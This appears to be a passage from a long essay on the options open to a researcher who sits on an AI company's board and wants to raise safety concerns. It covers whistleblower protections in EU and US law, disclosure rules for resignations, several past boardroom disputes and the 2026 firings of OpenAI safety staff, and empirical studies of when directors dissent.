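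Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected that the conditions fit few real cases. Whistleblowers often reveal harm that has already happened, or wrongdoing that physically hurts nobody, and they rarely prevent the harm they warn about. If the duty to speak depends on a good chance of success, hardly anyone has it. Davis instead based the duty on complicity, arguing that people have to speak out when their own work would otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing.

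This fits a director well. Her name reassures customers that somebody competent is watching, so she contributes to a rushed launch even if she voted against it. If she resigns without explanation, she stops contributing but does nothing to correct the impression she helped create. But someone pessimistic enough about AI could consider almost anyone who works at an AI company complicit in a wrong. De George's insistence on evidence and internal channels at least gives the company a chance to show that the critic is mistaken.

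### Reporting to a regulator

A regulator can demand documents, question executives and impose penalties, and a director can give it confidential facts that she couldn't safely publish. But she loses control of what happens next, and an investigation can take years. If her colleagues find out, they will probably treat her as an opponent and may withhold legal advice about the dispute. The regulator may also have no power to act, because six days of testing may be foolish without being illegal.

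Whether the law protects her depends heavily on where she is. Article 4 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), explicitly covers non-executive board members. To be protected, the director must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, consumer protection or data security. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act.

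Article 7 requires governments to encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up a channel for this, but they have to open it only to workers, so a director may have to raise the problem with the board instead. Article 10 lets her report directly to the authorities.

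Article 15 is stricter about going public. It protects her if she has already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, which usually means three months. Even without such a report, it protects her if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that going to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work.

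Under the European Union's rules, a researcher who tells only the board, waits three months and then publishes generally isn't protected unless one of the exceptions applies, because she never went to the authorities. She could easily make this mistake, since that sequence seems the most considerate to the company.

If she qualifies, the company can't hold her liable for breaking confidentiality, as long as she reasonably believed she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. If she loses her seat and sues, the company has to prove it had justified grounds for removing her. But the Directive doesn't change the rules on legal privilege, so she still can't publish the lawyers' memo. It also takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so the director of a European subsidiary can rely on it with some confidence, but the director of a Delaware corporation in San Francisco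 probably can't.

California offers her less protection. Early drafts of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, protected board members as whistleblowers, but according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, amendments in early September 2025 removed them. The law's special protection for reporting catastrophic risks now covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers board members.

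SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic risk, and to update the board every quarter on those reports and the company's response. A researcher-director should ask for these updates, because they may contain a warning that management hasn't mentioned.

American securities law doesn't help her much either. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2020), Robert Moody Jr., an independent agent who sat on the insurer's advisory board, said he had complained to its directors about violations of securities law. He alleged that the company then removed him from the advisory board, cancelled contracts with his agency and announced the end of its office lease. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case because Moody wasn't an employee, and declined to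 extend the Act to board members, "whether elected or advisory", who don't otherwise qualify as employees. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but the judge called it "hornbook law" that being a director doesn't by itself make someone an employee.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, a director generally can't collect one for misconduct that someone reported to her as a director or she learned about through the company's process for finding violations. She can collect one if she reasonably believes the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or if 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee or the chief legal officer. The SEC paid a former company officer between $475,000 and $575,000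 under the 120-day exception (*Former Company Officer Earns Half-Million Dollar Whistleblower Award*, 2015).

The 120 days work rather like the deadlines in coordinated disclosure, since the company gets a fixed time to act before the insider gains an incentive to report outside the company. But the rule affects only the reward, so a director with urgent information can report it on the first day.

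A few American rules protect everyone, including directors. A company can't enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, although there are limits for privileged legal advice. Federal trade secrets law protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It is a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. These rules may protect a director from legal action, but she can still lose her board seat.

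### Resigning and giving reasons

A director can resign at any time, and at a listed company her resignation can force the company to disclose why she left. American companies report major events to the SEC on Form 8-K, generally within four business days (Weil, 2023). Item 5.02 of the form covers departing directors. If an executive officer knows that a director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter she sent it about her reasons. It must also show her its account and file any reply she sends. If she resigns for another reason, the company only has to report that she left and when.

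A 2006 dispute at Hewlett-Packard tested this rule. The chairman had investigators find out which director was leaking to the press, and the board asked that director to resign. Another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest at how the chairman had handled the matter, and the company reported his departure without giving a reason. The SEC ruled in 2007 that it should have given one. PwC's *Section 217. Item 5.02* reproduces the resulting guidance, under which a disagreement about how the board deals with a director's alleged leaks counts as a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. A dispute about whether a colleague may publish her research would probably count too.

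A director who resigns over rushed testing can get her reasons into the company's filing, where investors will see them. Her letter will be public within days, so she should leave out confidential test results and legal advice, and have her own lawyer read it. If she writes that she is leaving to spend more time on her research, the public won't learn why she resigned.

She can also tell the chair in private that she will resign if the board approves the launch. PwC's *Section 117. Item 5.02* explains that a company doesn't have to report that a director is discussing or considering resignation, only that she has given notice of a decision. Investors therefore won't hear about it while she and the chair talk. But she can't do this often, and she should do it only if she means it.

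The rule applies to Anthropic, as it does to any listed American company. It doesn't apply to OpenAI yet, and even after OpenAI lists, it presumably wouldn't cover Kolter or Christiano, who are directors only of the Foundation. Either could resign without any filing, so he would have to announce his reasons himself.

A director who resigns gives up her vote, her committee seat and her access to information, but she keeps her duty of confidentiality. Her replacement may also be easier for management to deal with, and an empty seat can give the executives a majority, as Toner's resignation would have done in 2023. Resignation makes most sense when she can no longer change anything on the board, or when staying would imply that she endorses a claim she believes is false.

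### Publishing, and what happened to three sets of critics

Published criticism reaches customers, competitors and other researchers, and can correct a false impression that the director's presence on the board helped create. But it may turn her colleagues against her, and she can't take it back if she is wrong. Organisations have dealt with public critics in very different ways.

In 2006 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which exists partly to defend free speech, considered discouraging its directors from criticising it. Wendy Kaminer and Michael Meyers had publicly attacked its executive director, Anthony Romero, while serving on its board. They objected, among other things, to his agreeing to check staff against government terrorism watch lists. In May, the New York Times reported that a board committee had proposed new standards under which directors could publicly disagree with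 the ACLU's positions on civil liberties, within limits, but were not to criticise its board or staff. The committee warned that public disputes could damage support and fundraising.

Critics called the proposal a gag order, and the ACLU dropped it the following month. The committee may well have been right about the fundraising. But its standards would have let directors criticise the ACLU's views and not its management, even though overseeing management is much of a director's job. If an AI company adopted the same standards, a researcher on its board could publish her opinion on regulation but not her chapter on testing.

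Dartmouth College went further with Todd Zywicki, a law professor who joined its board of trustees in 2005 after winning an alumni vote. In an October 2007 speech to an education policy group in North Carolina, Zywicki attacked the college's leadership and called James Freedman, a former president of Dartmouth who had died the year before, "a truly evil man". He apologised for the remark about Freedman. The board reprimanded him that December, and in April 2009 it refused him a second term, although trustees normally got one.

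Zywicki had insulted a dead man, and his colleagues may also have had other reasons for not wanting him back, so his case is a limited guide to how a board would treat a careful critic. But the board didn't have to prove that he had leaked anything or breached a legal duty. It could reprimand him, wait sixteen months and let his term run out. A researcher whose chapter is accurate and polite could lose her seat in the same way.

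The third dispute involved advisers. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on new products. In May 2022 the ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and on 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Members of the ethics board objected publicly. Smith paused the project on 5 June, and the next day nine of the twelve members announced that they were resigning.

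The critics got at least a pause, though it is hard to say how much they contributed to it, because many other people had also condemned the idea. As advisers, they owed Axon no fiduciary duty, which made it easier for them to resign publicly, but they also had no power over the company. Smith could ignore their 8 to 4 vote, while a board of directors could have stopped the project with the same vote. A public resignation may be the strongest move available to advisers, but a director who resigns also gives up a binding vote, which the advisers never had.

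### Who can remove a director

A chief executive can't dismiss a director, but the stockholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation can, and they usually don't need a reason. They normally do need one if directors serve staggered terms. The other directors generally can't expel her, but they can take her off a committee or decline to nominate her again. A court can remove her in some cases if it finds that she breached her duty of loyalty.

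If one class of shares elects a director, Delaware law normally lets the holders of that class remove her without cause. At Anthropic, this should make the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust answerable to the trustees, not to the investors or the chief executive. The directors of a nonprofit often choose and remove each other. At OpenAI, the Foundation can replace any director of OpenAI Group at any time.

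People tend to be careful about criticising anyone who can dismiss them. A director whom the trustees appointed can risk annoying the chief executive, but she may hesitate to write that the trustees are neglecting their duties. A director whose colleagues decide on her reappointment has to keep a majority of them reasonably happy. If several of them are close to management, she may soften a chapter about management without being asked. She might also save her objections for the largest problems. That is sensible up to a point, but small problems may be early signs of larger ones.

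A board could reduce this pressure by giving a researcher-director a fixed term and promising not to count her published research against renewing it. It could also exclude executives from any vote on her seat and require written reasons for removing her. The board could still remove her if she leaked secrets or stopped coming to meetings. She should ask for these protections before she joins.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

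Employees have even less security. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and said they believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three had also heard rumours that somebody had shared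 a board-level memo, but they said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the reasons each of them said they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was fired over access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting work and, according to the letter, had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

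OpenAI rejected this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

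Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule in good faith, particularly if, as they say, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. The company may also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people it found troublesome. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence outsiders would need to settle the matter. But even if the firings were justified, they can frighten other employees, who don't know exactly what the rules allow either.

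A director in the same position would have kept her seat that week, because no executive could have dismissed her. She would also have had a strong claim to see the company's file on the dispute. But she would have had none of an employee's legal protection, and her duty of confidentiality would have been at least as strict.

Under SB 53, State of California's *California § 1107.1* (2025) protects safety staff who disclose a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who takes such a warning to a director may therefore be better protected than one who takes it to an outside evaluator, if a court would count the director as a person with authority over the employee. This gives researcher-directors a good reason to make themselves easy to reach.

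A director may also have to vote on whether to dismiss a whistleblower. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories*, a federal judge in California held that directors who vote to fire an employee in retaliation can be personally liable (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Scope of Federal Statutory Whistleblower Provisions*, 2015). A federal court in New York later read Sarbanes-Oxley differently and dismissed a former chief executive's claims against two directors of SunEdison, a solar energy company (JD Supra, *SDNY Rejects Director Liability*). Because the courts disagree, a director should ask for the evidence and the employee's account before voting.

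## What studies of board dissent show

Dartmouth's board refused Todd Zywicki a second term after he attacked its leadership, but a researcher-director can't judge from one case how much she risks by speaking out. Economists have modelled when directors criticise management, and have counted the votes and resignations of directors who did. Those directors mostly objected to acquisitions, accounts or appointments, and none of the studies covers directors who publish research. The results still help to explain when a private objection works.

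### Why directors keep quiet

*Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a board whose management can remove critical directors. The directors want to replace a bad manager, but they also want to keep their seats. A director who votes against the manager loses her seat unless a majority joins her, in which case the manager is replaced. She therefore keeps quiet until her evidence is so strong that her colleagues have probably noticed the problem too. As a result, the board votes unanimously for years and opposes the manager only in a crisis.

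Some invented numbers show how this could affect the computer scientist. She values stopping a rushed launch at 100, and she would lose 150 if she opposed it, failed and then lost her seat. If r is the chance that enough colleagues join her, she gains on average by objecting when

r × 100 > (1 − r) × 150

This is true when r is above 0.6. If she estimates r at 0.4, she votes for a launch she thinks is unsafe. A colleague with the same doubts and the same estimate also votes for it, though together they might have stopped it.

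A phone call before the meeting could solve this. Once each knows that the other has doubts, both might raise r to 0.7 and vote against the launch. So fear of removal is a good reason for a director to raise a criticism privately, provided she raises it with other directors and not only with the chief executive. A colleague may tell him, though, which would give him time to win over the other directors.

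Protecting her seat would also help. If a fixed term cut her loss from 150 to 50, she would object whenever r was above one in three, without needing the phone call.

### Why boards close ranks

Directors may hide their disagreements even if nobody can remove them from the board. *On committees of experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models two experts who each form a view of a project and then decide together whether to go ahead with it. A competent expert is always right and an incompetent one is only guessing, but neither expert knows whether he is competent. Outsiders see the decision and hear what the experts say about it, but don't find out whether it was correct. The experts care about the project and about looking competent.

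Suppose half of all experts are competent, and consider 800 pairs of them. In 200 pairs both are competent, so they always agree. In 400 pairs only one is competent, and they agree by luck in 200. In the remaining 200 pairs neither is competent, and they agree in 100. The 500 pairs that agree therefore contain 1,000 experts, of whom 600 (60%) are competent. The 300 pairs that disagree contain 600 experts, of whom 200 (33%) are competent.

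An outsider who hears two experts argue should therefore lower his estimate of the chance that each is competent from 50% to 33%, even though one of them may be right. The experts can avoid this by pretending they agreed all along. In their 2005 draft, Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

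The model generally supports raising criticism privately. If the experts care equally about their reputations, they tell each other the truth in the meeting, and the committee uses all their information. But if some care much more than others, those members may distort what they say even in private.

This research gives much less support to a rule that criticism must stay private. A board will issue the same statement whether its members agreed or argued for six hours, so outsiders learn nothing from it. Renes and Visser, in *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, tested similar ideas in a laboratory. When committee members had a reason to care how others judged them, their statements most often revealed nothing about their ability, and the people judging them learned to rely less on those statements. When members couldn't make statements, they distorted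 their decisions more often to impress. Forbidding directors to speak could therefore make their decisions worse.

How concern for reputation would skew the board's decisions depends on what the board does by default. Suppose it normally launches its AI models and halts one only if both experts see a danger. Outsiders who see a halt then know that the experts agreed, and they put each expert's chance of being competent at 60%. After a launch they put it at about 45%, since some launches follow a disagreement. Concern for reputation would therefore lead the board to halt too many AI models. This problem seems unlikely at an AI company, partly because the theoretical model leaves out pressure from management. The effect also depends on outsiders knowing about the halt.

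Visser and Swank allow for an exception that fits researchers fairly well. They say some committee members, such as an academic adviser, want to look like independent thinkers. Such a member can gain from disagreeing in public, so she may do it too readily, while her colleagues do it too rarely. She has good reason to show them her evidence before she publishes, because their bias is the opposite of hers.

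### Dissenting votes in China

Votes in American boardrooms are normally secret, but since 2004 Chinese listed companies have had to disclose the name and reasons of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every such vote from 2004 to 2012, involving 859 disputed proposals at 609 board meetings.

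Dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and just 5.9% of independent directors dissented even once in the nine years. Usually only one director dissented at a time. The most common subjects were investments and mergers, followed by deals with related parties, such as a loan guarantee for a firm that the controlling shareholder also owns. The disputed proposals still passed 92% of the time.

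To find out who dissents, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal. Younger directors and those with more favourable or neutral press coverage dissented more. Directors who shared a home town, university or former employer with the company's leaders dissented less. Chinese rules limit independent directors to two three-year terms, and directors in their first term, who could still be reappointed, were less likely to dissent than those in their last.

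Professors made up 37% of the independent directors but dissented no more than a mixed group of consultants, engineers and retired people. Accountants and lawyers had roughly twice that group's odds of dissenting. Many of the disputes were about accounts and legal duties, so expertise in the subject may matter more than an academic job. If so, an AI researcher reading a safety report is more like an accountant reviewing accounts than an economics professor judging a merger. But lawyers and accountants may also dissent more because they have more to lose professionally if they approve something improper.

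Dissenters were more likely to lose their seats. About 10.7% left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of their colleagues, and companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the others. But other companies seem to have valued them. Over the next three years, dissenters gained 0.15 more board seats elsewhere than colleagues from the same board, and directors who had been little known accounted for the gain.

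Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, found worse effects on careers than Jiang and colleagues did. In their sample of Chinese companies, dissent made a director significantly more likely to leave the market for directors altogether, which they estimated as a loss of more than 10% of annual income. They found no significant difference for accountants and lawyers, or for academics. Jiang and colleagues counted votes, while by their account Ma and Khanna used written opinions that a board's independent directors issue together. That may explain some of the conflict, but the effect on a director's later career remains uncertain. Both teams agree that a dissenter puts her current seat at risk.

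Ma and Khanna found that 27% of dissent came in the last 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left, a period that covers only 4% of an average director's tenure. Directors therefore dissented about nine times as often in those days as in the rest of their time on the board. Dissent was also more common once the chair who had appointed the director was gone, which Ma and Khanna attribute in the published version of the study (2015) to the end of an exchange of favours. Some of these directors may have been leaving because of the dispute, but others probably had doubts much earlier and waited until they had little to lose by speaking.

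A researcher could easily do the same with a private criticism, and end up speaking only when she no longer has a vote.

Ma and Khanna also found that dissenters usually gave mild reasons and rarely criticised management openly. In a summary of their work, Khanna and Ma (2013) describe a dilemma for directors, who need a public reputation for watching management closely and a private one for being friendly to it.

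### What public dissent does to a company

Dissent in China rarely stopped a proposal, but it alerted people outside the board. Press coverage of the company jumped, and its share price fell an average of 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market in the three weeks around the announcement. New bank loans, which averaged 26.7% of a company's assets, fell by 4.9 percentage points in the following year compared with similar companies. China's securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. Jiang and colleagues call this passive monitoring, because the director informs others without changing the decision herself.

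Ma and Khanna measured a smaller fall in the share price, 0.97%. Neither figure isolates the effect of disagreement, because dissent was more common at companies with poor results and large sums tied up with related parties. Investors may have been reacting to a real problem that the director had revealed. Asking her to keep quiet would delay the fall without fixing the problem.

These results support Altman's belief that a director's criticism carries a lot of weight, at least with investors and regulators. Banks, journalists and regulators don't see a private memo to the board, so it has to persuade the directors without pressure from them.

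### A public option strengthens a private objection

Independent directors rarely dissent. They may be too timid to object, or they may object before the meeting and get what they want. In *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas*, Malenko, Masulis and Wang (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart with much more data, covering 10.8 million votes by directors of 3,658 Chinese companies from 2005 to 2018. Independent directors dissented in 0.079% of their votes, or about once in 1,260.

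Directors appointed by large minority shareholders dissented four times as often, but still in only 0.3% of their votes. These directors typically held no more than one seat on a board of nine, so they could almost never win a vote. But the shareholders who appointed them could later oppose the company's proposals at the shareholders' meeting.

Malenko and colleagues used a rule change to test whether this threat mattered. After 2014, companies listed in Shenzhen had to show the votes of shareholders with stakes below 5% next to each proposal, and report how many of these shareholders had voted. In Shanghai, the votes appeared only at the end of a long report. The change made opposition from small shareholders more embarrassing in Shenzhen.

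Shenzhen boards with directors whose backers held stakes of 4% to 5% then saw fewer related-party deals. The estimate implies that one such director on a board of nine reduced these deals' share of all proposals by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 6.7%. The new rule didn't help directors whose backers held 5% to 6%, and the study found no clear change for them. This makes it more likely that the rule caused the change.

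Shareholder support for a deal put to a vote was about 19 percentage points lower if a director with a large minority backer had opposed it. The rule also reduced the number of deals that shareholders don't vote on, probably because the backers could retaliate by opposing other proposals.

Private objections seem to work better when everyone knows that the matter could become public. This is the best evidence for giving a researcher-director a written right to publish, even if she always goes to the board first. If she needed approval to publish, she would lose the option that makes her private criticism effective.

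She should use that option by giving the board a fixed publication date. Threatening to publish unless the chief executive gives in would look too much like Simon Michael's pressure on Shocking Technologies.

The comparison with China is inexact because a shareholder's vote can defeat a proposal, while a director's paper can only embarrass the people who proposed it. An AI company that expects little embarrassment may ignore her.

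### American directors who resigned in public

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, searched the American press from 1990 to 2003 for outside directors who had announced their resignations. Their final sample had 52 announcements by 69 directors. In half, the directors said they were too busy or gave a similar personal reason. Dewally and Peck classed the other half as conflicts, most often with uncooperative management.

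Directors in the conflict group tended to come from small boards with fewer outsiders, where the chief executive was often also the chair. The companies' sales and profits had been falling, and there were signs that managers had made earnings look better than they were. The directors who left understood the accounts and had reputations to protect. They were typically in their mid-fifties with a background in finance, and many had sat on the audit or pay committee.

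Share prices fell by 3.10% relative to the market over the three days around a conflict announcement, but didn't change significantly when directors said they were busy. Over the next six months, the companies that directors had criticised changed their managers more often, and their shares did better than the market.

Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pushed these boards to act. This is plausible, but the conflict group had only 26 announcements, and in about seven the director gave no reason. A company in serious trouble may also replace its managers whether or not a director complains. The study is better evidence that a company can survive a director's resigning with public criticism than that such criticism saves it.

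Most directors leave without saying anything publicly. In *The dark side of outside directors*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found that after a director's surprise departure, the company was likely to do worse, and more likely to correct its accounts or face a fraud suit. According to a summary by Gocek (2017), a further test suggested that the departures didn't cause the trouble, and that the directors had seen it coming and left. A researcher who resigns quietly over safety would likewise protect her own reputation.

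Disclosure rules strongly affect how much board dissent becomes public. *Boardroom Brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) examines disputes that ended in directors' resignations. According to Dewally and Peck, an early version covered 168 resignations from 1995 to 2006, more than 42% of them in the last two years. The SEC had introduced its rule on disclosing such disputes in 2004. Disputes probably didn't become that much more common so quickly, so many earlier ones probably went unreported.

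### Objections that leave no record

Researchers still can't see most private criticism. Suppose 100 directors each object to a different proposal before a meeting. Management fixes 80 of the proposals, the other 20 directors vote against the proposals they objected to, and 18 of those 20 pass. Anyone who counts only the votes will conclude that dissent fails 90% of the time, although 82 of the 100 objections worked. If management had ignored the 80 objections and those directors had dropped them, the votes would look the same.

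Board minutes can reveal a little more. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of minutes from Israeli companies, in which directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings. That is more than three times the rate of dissent in China, though the countries differ in many ways. Minutes don't include phone calls made before the meeting. Malenko and colleagues interviewed seven directors of Chinese companies, who all confirmed that directors are active before the board meets.

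Directors who go public are also unusual. In China they were younger and better known than their colleagues, and often close to leaving. In the United States they came from weak boards at struggling companies. A professor with a secure job who criticises a thriving AI company might face less retaliation than they did, and her criticism might move the share price less. She might also have less effect, because the board of a company with record revenue feels little pressure to change.

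A dissenting vote concerns one proposal and usually comes with a sentence or two of explanation. A paper can set out evidence, compare the company with its rivals and stay in circulation for years, so it could inform the public more and annoy management more. A director who publishes a paper also has to go on working with the people she criticised, unlike one who resigns.

The studies measure harm to a company mainly by its share price, which can't be used for a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation. Khanna and Ma expected later research to move on to start-ups and nonprofits. So far, too few researchers have published while sitting on AI companies' boards to support a statistical study.
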